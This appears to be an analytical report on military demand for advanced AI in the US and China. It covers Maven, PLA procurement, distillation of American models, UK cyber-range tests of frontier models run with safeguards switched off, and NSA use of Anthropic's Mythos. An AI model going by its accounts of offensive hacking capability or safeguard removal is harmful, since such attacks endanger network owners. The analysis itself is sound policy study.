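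The name is poor evidence of what the military wants, since the White House imposed it on every agency, including those with no interest in weapons. But it could still influence an AI race. A foreign planner who reads that the Pentagon has a Super Intelligence Office, without being able to see what it does, may conclude that the United States has a programme to build superintelligence and recommend starting one in response.

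### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System shows what the military values in AI it already uses. Palantir, an American data company, built it to combine intelligence from many sources, show commanders what is happening on the battlefield and help them direct their forces. Vincent reports that its use across the armed forces surged in 2026, after Pentagon leaders ordered that it be made a permanent programme. According to MeriTalk, the 2027 request for AI and command networks would also support it.

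The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Before such a strike, people have to find the target, check it, match it with a weapon and pass it to whoever will attack. Software that shortens each step lets the same staff handle many more targets. Lackey says commands need "decision-speed tools", and speed is clearly a large part of Maven's appeal. AI can provide that speed by doing familiar staff work quickly, even if it does none of it better than the best human planners.

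The war also led to the most serious accusation against military AI so far, after a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such cases and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the error came from the software, the information fed into it or the people who approved the target.

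These explanations are compatible. An operator with a minute to check a target may miss that the imagery is years old, even if the software has handled it correctly, and a smarter model given the same imagery could make the same mistake. If the officials' account is right, the remedies would be fresher data and more time for human checks. Longer checks would reduce the speed for which the military bought Maven.

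### Calls for AGI

Demand for AGI is easier to find in Congress and in military writing than in the Pentagon's own plans. The AGI steering committee that Congress required in the 2026 defence law is due to report in January 2027. If it recommends that the Pentagon pay for AGI, and the department then requests the money, the evidence of military demand will be much stronger. The committee's existence is weaker evidence, because a prudent military would want officials to plan for AGI even if it expected the technology to come entirely from private companies.

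Some people with military backgrounds want to go further. Ben Zweibelson, a retired Army officer who writes on military theory, urges the United States to win a race to AGI. Such writers can influence what the next generation of officers asks for, but Zweibelson does not set requirements for the Pentagon, and Hegseth's memorandum does not adopt that goal.

A new planning project, Project Meridian, may bring the question of superintelligence closer to the Pentagon's leadership. Hegseth launched it when he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, to identify the technologies the military will need to master in future wars. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, oversees the project, and its directors include Elon Musk of the AI developer SpaceXAI and Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril. If they recommended superintelligence, it would be hard to tell whether the demand came from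 the armed forces or from prospective suppliers.

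## The Chinese military's pursuit of AI

Planners in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have more reason than any other foreign planners to study the Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office. The PLA's own slogan is "intelligentized" warfare, which means fighting in which AI helps to gather information, choose targets and control weapons. This goal is less ambitious than superintelligence, because the AI does not have to be smarter than the people who use it.

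### The idea of intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the PLA in three stages. Mechanization gave it up-to-date ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization linked them through data networks, and intelligentization adds AI that can interpret the data. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this third stage with the PLA's long-standing view that information decides modern wars. PLA doctrine calls for paralysing an enemy by hitting the few points its other forces depend on, such as sensors, communications and command posts. To find those points, officers have to combine data from many sources faster than the enemy can react, and Chinese strategists expect AI to help.

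On 30 July 2026, Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, told a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and "gradually build an intelligent military system". *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) takes the remarks from Xinhua, the state news agency. They mention neither AGI nor superintelligence. Xi did ask for "decisive" advances in modernisation as a whole, but "gradually" suggests a much slower pace than the 30-day and six-month deadlines that Hegseth set in January.

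China's big defence manufacturers have struggled to develop the technology for this third stage, so the PLA turns to civilian companies under a policy called military-civil fusion. It has asked for DJI's drones, Unitree's robot dogs and iFlytek's algorithms. Like the Pentagon, it depends on firms that built their products mainly for other customers.

### Commanders and machines

PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, is the best public record of what the Chinese military tells its officers about AI. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim, a professor of international relations in Japan, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used Chinese keywords to select about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control, then searched those for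 combinations of phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human the final decision or responsibility for it.

| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Asserting the commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Linking AI to the quality of its data | 9 | 77 | 8.6 times |

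Much of the growth in assertions of human authority reflects the growth in writing about AI. They appeared in 4.7 percent of AI articles in 2018 and 6.1 percent in 2025, so the paper's editors seem to have kept repeating an old message as enthusiasm for the technology grew. The usual argument is that only a human can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. An article from New Year's Eve 2024, quoted in The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025), added that AI lacks self-awareness and should be limited to tasks such as data analysis, simulation and planning. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that the paper has also warned that AI models may endorse a user's blatant errors to please them.

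A keyword search shows how often a phrase appears, but it can misrepresent what an individual article says. The paper also prints nothing without official approval, so Lim's counts show what the military is willing to tell its officers rather than what those officers believe.

Lim attributes the leadership's interest in AI partly to the purge of senior commanders. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA commanders with substantial operational experience. The Central Military Commission normally has seven members and now has two, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders. Xi could fill the commission at a single party meeting but has not done so. Lim concludes that Xi distrusts his commanders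 and hopes machines can make up for the experience lost in the purge.

This is plausible but hard to prove. Xi has not given that reason, and the PLA was enthusiastic about AI years before Zhang and Liu fell from power. Probasco and colleagues offer some support, finding that the PLA sees AI decision software as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the related possibility that leaders facing continued corruption in the high ranks will turn to AI command systems to protect against disloyalty.

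If Lim is right, the purge also makes the remedy less likely to work. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and software trained on their reports will learn the exaggerations. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar would be much less affected. PLA Daily often discusses bad data, and it has mentioned fabricated data more often in 2026, but Lim found no article that connected the purge with the data that military AI needs. Its writers may not see the connection, or may know they cannot publish it.

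PLA Daily describes using AI to sort data, draft options and run simulations, which existing systems can already attempt. The articles do not rule out a wish for superintelligence, since a general could keep the final say over an adviser that plans better than any human staff. Xi may also have accepted some limit on military AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after Xi met President Trump in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's brief account of the meeting added little detail.

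### What the PLA tries to buy

Purchasing records are a better guide to demand than newspaper articles, because a unit that asks for bids expects to spend money. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted software to predict the course of international events from news and other public sources. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others asked for tools to make or detect deepfakes, or to recognise people by how they walk.

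Most of these requests had small budgets and delivery times of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. A company can adapt an existing model with that much money and time, but it could not build a frontier model. The PLA seems to be trying out many prototypes.

Many of the requests were for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. They suggest that the PLA is responding to existing American forces, but do not show that it is trying to match an American superintelligence programme.

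The records leave out everything classified, which is a large gap. The PLA published these requests to attract companies that had never worked with it, and it would be unlikely to advertise a secret project this way.

The closest public evidence of the Chinese military seeking frontier AI is its requests for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe several requests that name models from DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract information and analyse flight paths. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles, produce propaganda or run "intelligent attack" exercises on a training network. McFaul and Bresnick believe that companies, not the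 government, develop China's most capable models. If so, the PLA gets better AI when DeepSeek improves its models, whether or not the PLA funded the work.

Some PLA units also want American chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. The laboratory planned to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models on them for research into how objects appear to electromagnetic and infrared sensors. In July 2025 a unit requested a server with Nvidia's less powerful H20 chips for simulations. A year earlier, another had asked to rent time on a supercomputer whose owner could supply Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests between 2023 and 2026 for advanced American-designed hardware.

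Sixteen H100s would fill about two ordinary AI servers, while companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips. The laboratory could use its 16 to run or adjust a medium-sized model, but not to train one that rivals the best.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The requests show that some units wanted American chips, although many others specified Chinese technology. McFaul and Bresnick, who wrote in support of tighter export controls, concede that they cannot estimate how many American chips the PLA uses.

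### Training small models on American ones

Chinese military researchers have also found a way to benefit from American AI without buying American chips. Reuters, with research from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on a technique called distillation (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). In distillation, researchers put many questions to a large model, save its answers and train a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model is usually less capable overall, but it can come close on the tasks it was trained on, and it needs far less computing power.

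Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted AI to summarise military software but thought outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore used distillation: they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise some code and trained a Chinese model on the summaries. The Chinese model could then run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a program that monitors social media. Anthropic says that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China and that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the originals.

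Sunny Cheung, who analysed more than 60 of the papers for Jamestown, thinks the larger model's reasoning is the most valuable thing the researchers take. A small model learns more when trained on each step towards an answer than when trained on the answer alone. Cheung believes military scientists are systematically collecting such steps for surveillance, cyber warfare and battlefield decisions.

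These projects suggest that the PLA wants AI that it can control completely and run on modest equipment. A 2024 paper from its National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that it could help a drone navigate and choose targets after the drone lost contact with its operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for drones, ships and unmanned submarines in a simulated sea battle.

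Distillation also suits a military that is short of computing power, because someone else has already paid to train the large model. But its use does not prove a shortage, since a drone can only carry hardware for a small model, however much computing power the military has elsewhere. Not all the papers show dependence on American companies. AsiaOne does not link the drone study or the naval one to an American model, and AI companies everywhere distil their own models. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is about distilling other companies' models without permission. Beijing rejects the accusation and says that American firms have used similar methods.

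The American models in these examples were not the best commercially available. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Distillation lets researchers follow the leaders cheaply, but they would have difficulty overtaking them this way, because the small model mostly learns what the large one can already do.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The PLA has not asked for superintelligence in any of its published requests. The party, the companies and the army do not seem to want the same thing, although Americans who argue for racing China on AI often treat the country as a single competitor.

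The party's main AI policy is about adoption. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers' goal "is not to achieve AGI". His article *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing to make AI cheaper, spread it more widely and build it into physical products, partly because of government policy and partly because of constraints on the industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson (2026), in an interview for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Chinese officials also want to monitor and steer how people use AI. Leaders with that priority might well be wary of a system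 that nobody could control.

In October 2025 Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation disagreed, arguing that AGI had "quietly become central" to Beijing's strategy. Much of his evidence was policy documents that use the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The translator of Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) thinks most of Johnson's examples fit the second meaning better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, goes much further than Chan and calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But he has acknowledged that he could not see into China's defence sector, where a hidden programme would most likely be.

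The Chinese Communist Party may be taking superintelligence more seriously now. In November 2026 its theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not propose slowing down, and jacquesthibs reports that some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. It is also unclear from the warning whether China will race or negotiate, since fear of superintelligence could lead a government to do either.

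The companies are openly more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says AGI is his company's goal, and Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a private meeting with investors in May 2026 that shows the same commitment. Alibaba has publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence, according to CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025). Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers as trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Jacquesthibs thinks Chinese firms now believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence as seriously.

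Chinese companies that want AGI may not be able to build it first. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who believes Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most analysts think, told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American companies' work on alignment and security. If he is right, faster progress in the United States would speed up China's companies too, even without any order from the PLA. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. They may expect this partly because China is strong in robotics and short of chips.

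The Chinese military's clearest statement on AGI is an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng that PLA Daily published in January 2025. Both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who has been a major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargame. They spell out the term for AGI once in Chinese and then use the English abbreviation, which avoids confusion with general-purpose AI. They expect AGI to speed up science and to give attackers such an advantage that the best defence would be to strike first, which would create new security dilemmas. They reject the idea that it would merely improve existing weapons, and they doubt that humans could control something cleverer than themselves.

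Rong and Hu recommend that the PLA "boldly embrace" AGI while remaining cautious, and prepare for a surprise attack by an enemy's AGI. This shows that senior military academics were thinking seriously about AGI, but it is far from a programme to build it. Their translator found no visible follow-up, and PLA writing has since concentrated on practical matters such as how to use DeepSeek.

China's shortage of chips makes its intentions hard to judge. A government might promote efficient models, robots and wide adoption because it lacks the computing power to pursue superintelligence, or because it has no interest in superintelligence. Analysts could learn more from what Beijing does when it can get more chips. The United States began to license sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China in December 2025. If Beijing gave most of those chips to one or two companies to train much larger models,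 there would be stronger evidence that it is racing to build superintelligence. So far it has told Chinese laboratories to limit their use of foreign chips. This must slow them down in the short term, but it would make sense for a government preparing for a long race without American suppliers.

If Chinese companies' best researchers stopped publishing and their best models disappeared from public view, that would be another sign of a secret race for a decisive weapon. The companies still release many of their strongest models for anyone to download, which would be strange if they were taking part in such a race. Public calls for more effort are weaker evidence than they seem. *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford* (Zhou, 2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or lose power, which suggests that he thinks Beijing is not yet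 doing enough.

The strongest evidence that the PLA itself is seeking superintelligent AI would be a request for thousands of advanced chips, a project lasting years, or a requirement that a system outperform human experts. The PLA could keep all of these out of its public tenders, and experts told Euronews in *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear. But a secret frontier project would still need a very large data centre and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than procurement documents.

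## Government interest in AI models that can attack computer networks

AI companies already make models that can attack computer networks, so a government that wants one may not need a secret data centre of its own. Hacking is the ability of present AI that comes closest to a strategic weapon. A model that could break into enough of an enemy's networks at once might deliver the disabling first cyber strike that Mitre described to senators, or sabotage a rival's AI project. Such a model could be excellent at hacking but no better than people at most other things, so it would not have to be superintelligent.

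The events of 2026 mostly suggest that companies built AI models that can attack computer networks before armed forces asked for them. If armed forces had asked first, these models would be the best example for the popular claim that military demand drives the AI race.

### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must break into one isolated system. A real attack takes many steps across many machines, so the institute also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model must carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the attack.

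Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a multi-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the simpler tests, it succeeded on 73 percent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

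The Last Ones was an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

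OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete The Last Ones, and in May a newer version of Mythos completed both ranges. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

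The institute spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The builders of earlier ranges had deliberately left a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many recommended security practices. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the results on 1 December, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the times and costs:

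| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive.

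The conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. With the safeguards on, a member of the public should get much less help from the same model. For judging military use, the lack of a security team matters more than the lack of safeguards. A government agency might well obtain a version without safeguards, but people would presumably be watching any network worth attacking in a war.

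The results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", the level of cyber capability that requires its strictest precautions. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. A military would want close to the same abilities in a cyber weapon, but OpenAI wrote the definition to decide when a model needs more protection. After seeing early signs of this ability in Astra, OpenAI tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily.

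### Cheap attacks

A strategic weapon is most valuable to a government when others cannot get it. AI network attacks are already cheap, and some capable models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. According to The Decoder, a long attempt at one of the institute's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 for two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones.

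At the present rate of progress, AI models improve considerably in seven months. GLM-5.2 only did about as well as Opus 4.5, and the AI Security Institute has cautioned that its earlier comparisons can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A government with early access to the best models might therefore have a real but temporary advantage.

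Criminals have begun to use the AI models available to them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency partly blamed cheap open models, but said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. These attacks are a serious problem for badly protected organisations but hardly resemble a disabling strike on a major power.

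### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Mythos had worried officials in Washington since April, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, added to their concern. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system for examining the most capable models before release.

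A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other agencies. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Under the order's wording, this period comes before release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. Most press accounts instead describe it as 30 days before public release.

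Developers can refuse to take part, and the order rules out using this system to require a licence for new models. The Commerce Department already ran a voluntary testing programme that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order's main change was to put the NSA in charge of deciding which models qualify. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, spies on foreign communications and protects American military and intelligence networks, so it has reasons to want both better attacks and better defences.

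The order's stated purposes are defensive. The order directs agencies to protect their own networks, coordinate fixes for software flaws, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The access agreements can limit how the government uses a model, but the order does not forbid the NSA from studying one for use in attacks.

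#### How 90 days became 30

A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed the ceremony, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that he postponed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology industry leaders. Trump was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). On 2 June he signed the version that allows 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also links the change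 to industry complaints about overregulation.

In this case, the pressure for speed came from the companies and a president who shared their worry about losing a lead. If military demand were hurrying AI companies, one would expect security officials to press for quick releases instead. The longer period would have given the NSA more time with each model. But nobody has published what the NSA asked for, so it may have been content with 30 days.

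### What intelligence agencies do with the models

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely and at first gave it to about 40 organisations, only 12 of which it named. In April a source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, although the Pentagon had moved in February to bar Anthropic from defence work as a "supply chain risk". Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) also reports that British intelligence agencies had access through the AI Security Institute, which was testing the model.

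Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described a White House effort to negotiate use of the model across the federal government. By the end of April, officials were drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the ban, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026).

Intelligence agencies may have wanted Mythos in particular because it could run on older chips. They did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. The New York Times reported this and also that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had personally approved supplying the NSA, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*.

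#### Defence

The NSA first used Mythos to examine its own systems and then began looking for weaknesses in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. Other early users also used it to examine their own networks.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An American official then told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the NSA's own testers had used Mythos in an authorised exercise to check the security of internal networks. It remains unclear how much Mythos achieved and how much access the testers gave it at the start, so the episode is poor evidence that a foreign attacker could do the same from outside.

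Government restrictions later interrupted some of the NSA's work. The government had spent months looking for ways to use Anthropic's models, but in June the administration imposed export controls on the company on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to pull back the release of its newest models. As a result, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), though the agency may have kept earlier versions.

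#### Attack

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to adapt Mythos and support its use. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* takes the report to mean that the agency already used the model for offensive operations, and adds that Mythos could help break into Chinese or Iranian networks. TechRepublic is more cautious, saying of the same report that the NSA was beginning to explore such uses. Neither article establishes that anyone has used Mythos in a live attack.

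The NSA has not disclosed which foreign networks, if any, it has attacked with AI, what Anthropic's engineers do at the agency, or whether it has versions of the models without safeguards. The benchmark under the June order is classified, so outsiders cannot tell how capable a model must be to qualify. Almost everything known about the NSA's use of Mythos comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to influence the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The agency's public statements are mostly about defence. In October, for example, its newly named Super Intelligence Security Center helped issue advice on preparing for AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026).

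### Which came first?

The simplest explanation is that companies were building better general-purpose models, and those models could also hack. The AI Security Institute increasingly sees attack skills as a by-product of progress in areas such as programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A programmer who can read a large piece of software and work out why it fails has most of the skills needed to break into it, and the same seems to be true of models.

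The institute tests finished models, so it can judge which skills improve together better than it can judge what a company was trying to achieve in training. But the timing supports its view. OpenAI reached a similar level within weeks of Anthropic, and Chinese open models are some months behind but improving at the same tasks. These companies have very different relations with the US government. If Pentagon demand had been the main cause, it would be odd for the breakthrough to come from the one company the Pentagon was trying to ban.

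Alternatively, companies may have expected governments to become customers and protectors, and chosen what to build accordingly. GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that at least one company was making a product specifically for security work before Trump signed the order. It does not show that the state was the intended buyer, because banks, software companies and power grid operators also want to find flaws in their systems. Anthropic expanded its early-access programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, so the NSA was one user among many. Mythos's ability to run on older chips suited the agency well, but it could equally have been meant to save every customer money.

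Better evidence for this second explanation would be a government contract or an internal company plan from before April 2026 that asked for a model able to attack networks. No such contract or plan is publicly known for Mythos. A classified contract could exist, and companies might anticipate what a customer wants without waiting for a contract. But the public evidence favours commercial progress as the explanation for the first models that could attack whole networks.

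The two explanations may be harder to separate for later models. Since June 2026, developers have known that the NSA judges their models' hacking ability and that the government wants to spread the most capable ones to hospitals, utilities and its own agencies. Engineers who adapt a model for the NSA also learn what the agency finds useful, and they could use that knowledge in the next version. Government interest has also had drawbacks for developers, including a delay before release and, in Anthropic's case, export controls. A company deciding how much to invest in hacking ability would have to weigh these drawbacks against possible sales.

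Other governments are reacting to what the models can do, regardless of who first wanted those capabilities. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. China's top intelligence official has voiced similar concerns, according to Martin. A model that finds flaws for a network's owner to repair can also find them for an intruder, which creates a security dilemma. Chinese officials who read that Anthropic engineers are working inside the NSA cannot tell whether the engineers are helping to repair American networks or to break into Chinese ones, and would be prudent to assume they are helping with break-ins.

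## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four AI companies

Anthropic reportedly has engineers working inside the NSA. In 2018, Google employees protested their company's much more limited involvement in national security work. Google was supplying software that identified objects in drone video for Project Maven, the forerunner of the system that American forces later used against Iran. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and some resigned. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building weapons.

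In 2025, Google and three other leading AI companies each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The contracts connect the armed forces directly with companies that build frontier models, so they are a good place to look for evidence of whether military demand changes what those companies gain by building more powerful AI.

### Looser rules on military use

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. It kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*. The company said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping DARPA develop. TechRadar reports that several OpenAI employees have said the Pentagon was able to use the company's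 models during the old ban through Microsoft, which had a licence for the technology and did not apply the same policy.

Meta followed in November 2024, allowing American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, despite its general ban on military uses. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that this would help American security and that the world should adopt American open models rather than Chinese ones. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the PLA had adapted an older Llama model without permission, so the ban had evidently not stopped them.

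Google dropped its promise not to build weapons in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Meta and Google both appealed to international rivalry, which is a convenient argument for companies that want defence work, whether or not their executives believe it. The AI companies' earlier conduct is better evidence of their motives. OpenAI and DeepMind did not need a military customer to start pursuing AGI. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 to build AGI, and it released ChatGPT and GPT-4 while it still banned military use. DeepMind pursued AGI throughout the years when Google refused to work on weapons.

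### What the companies agreed to build

The Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract in June 2025 and the other three on 14 July. All four are "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. AI companies tend to prefer such terms. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, a doctoral thesis based on surveys and interviews, found that AI firms already considered the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

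The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), an official list of the day's awards, describes each company's task as developing "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both combat and office work. (xAI's award is presumably listed under the name AIQ Phase LLC.) Taken alone, this wording could mean that the Pentagon was paying for new frontier models, which would strongly support the popular claim.

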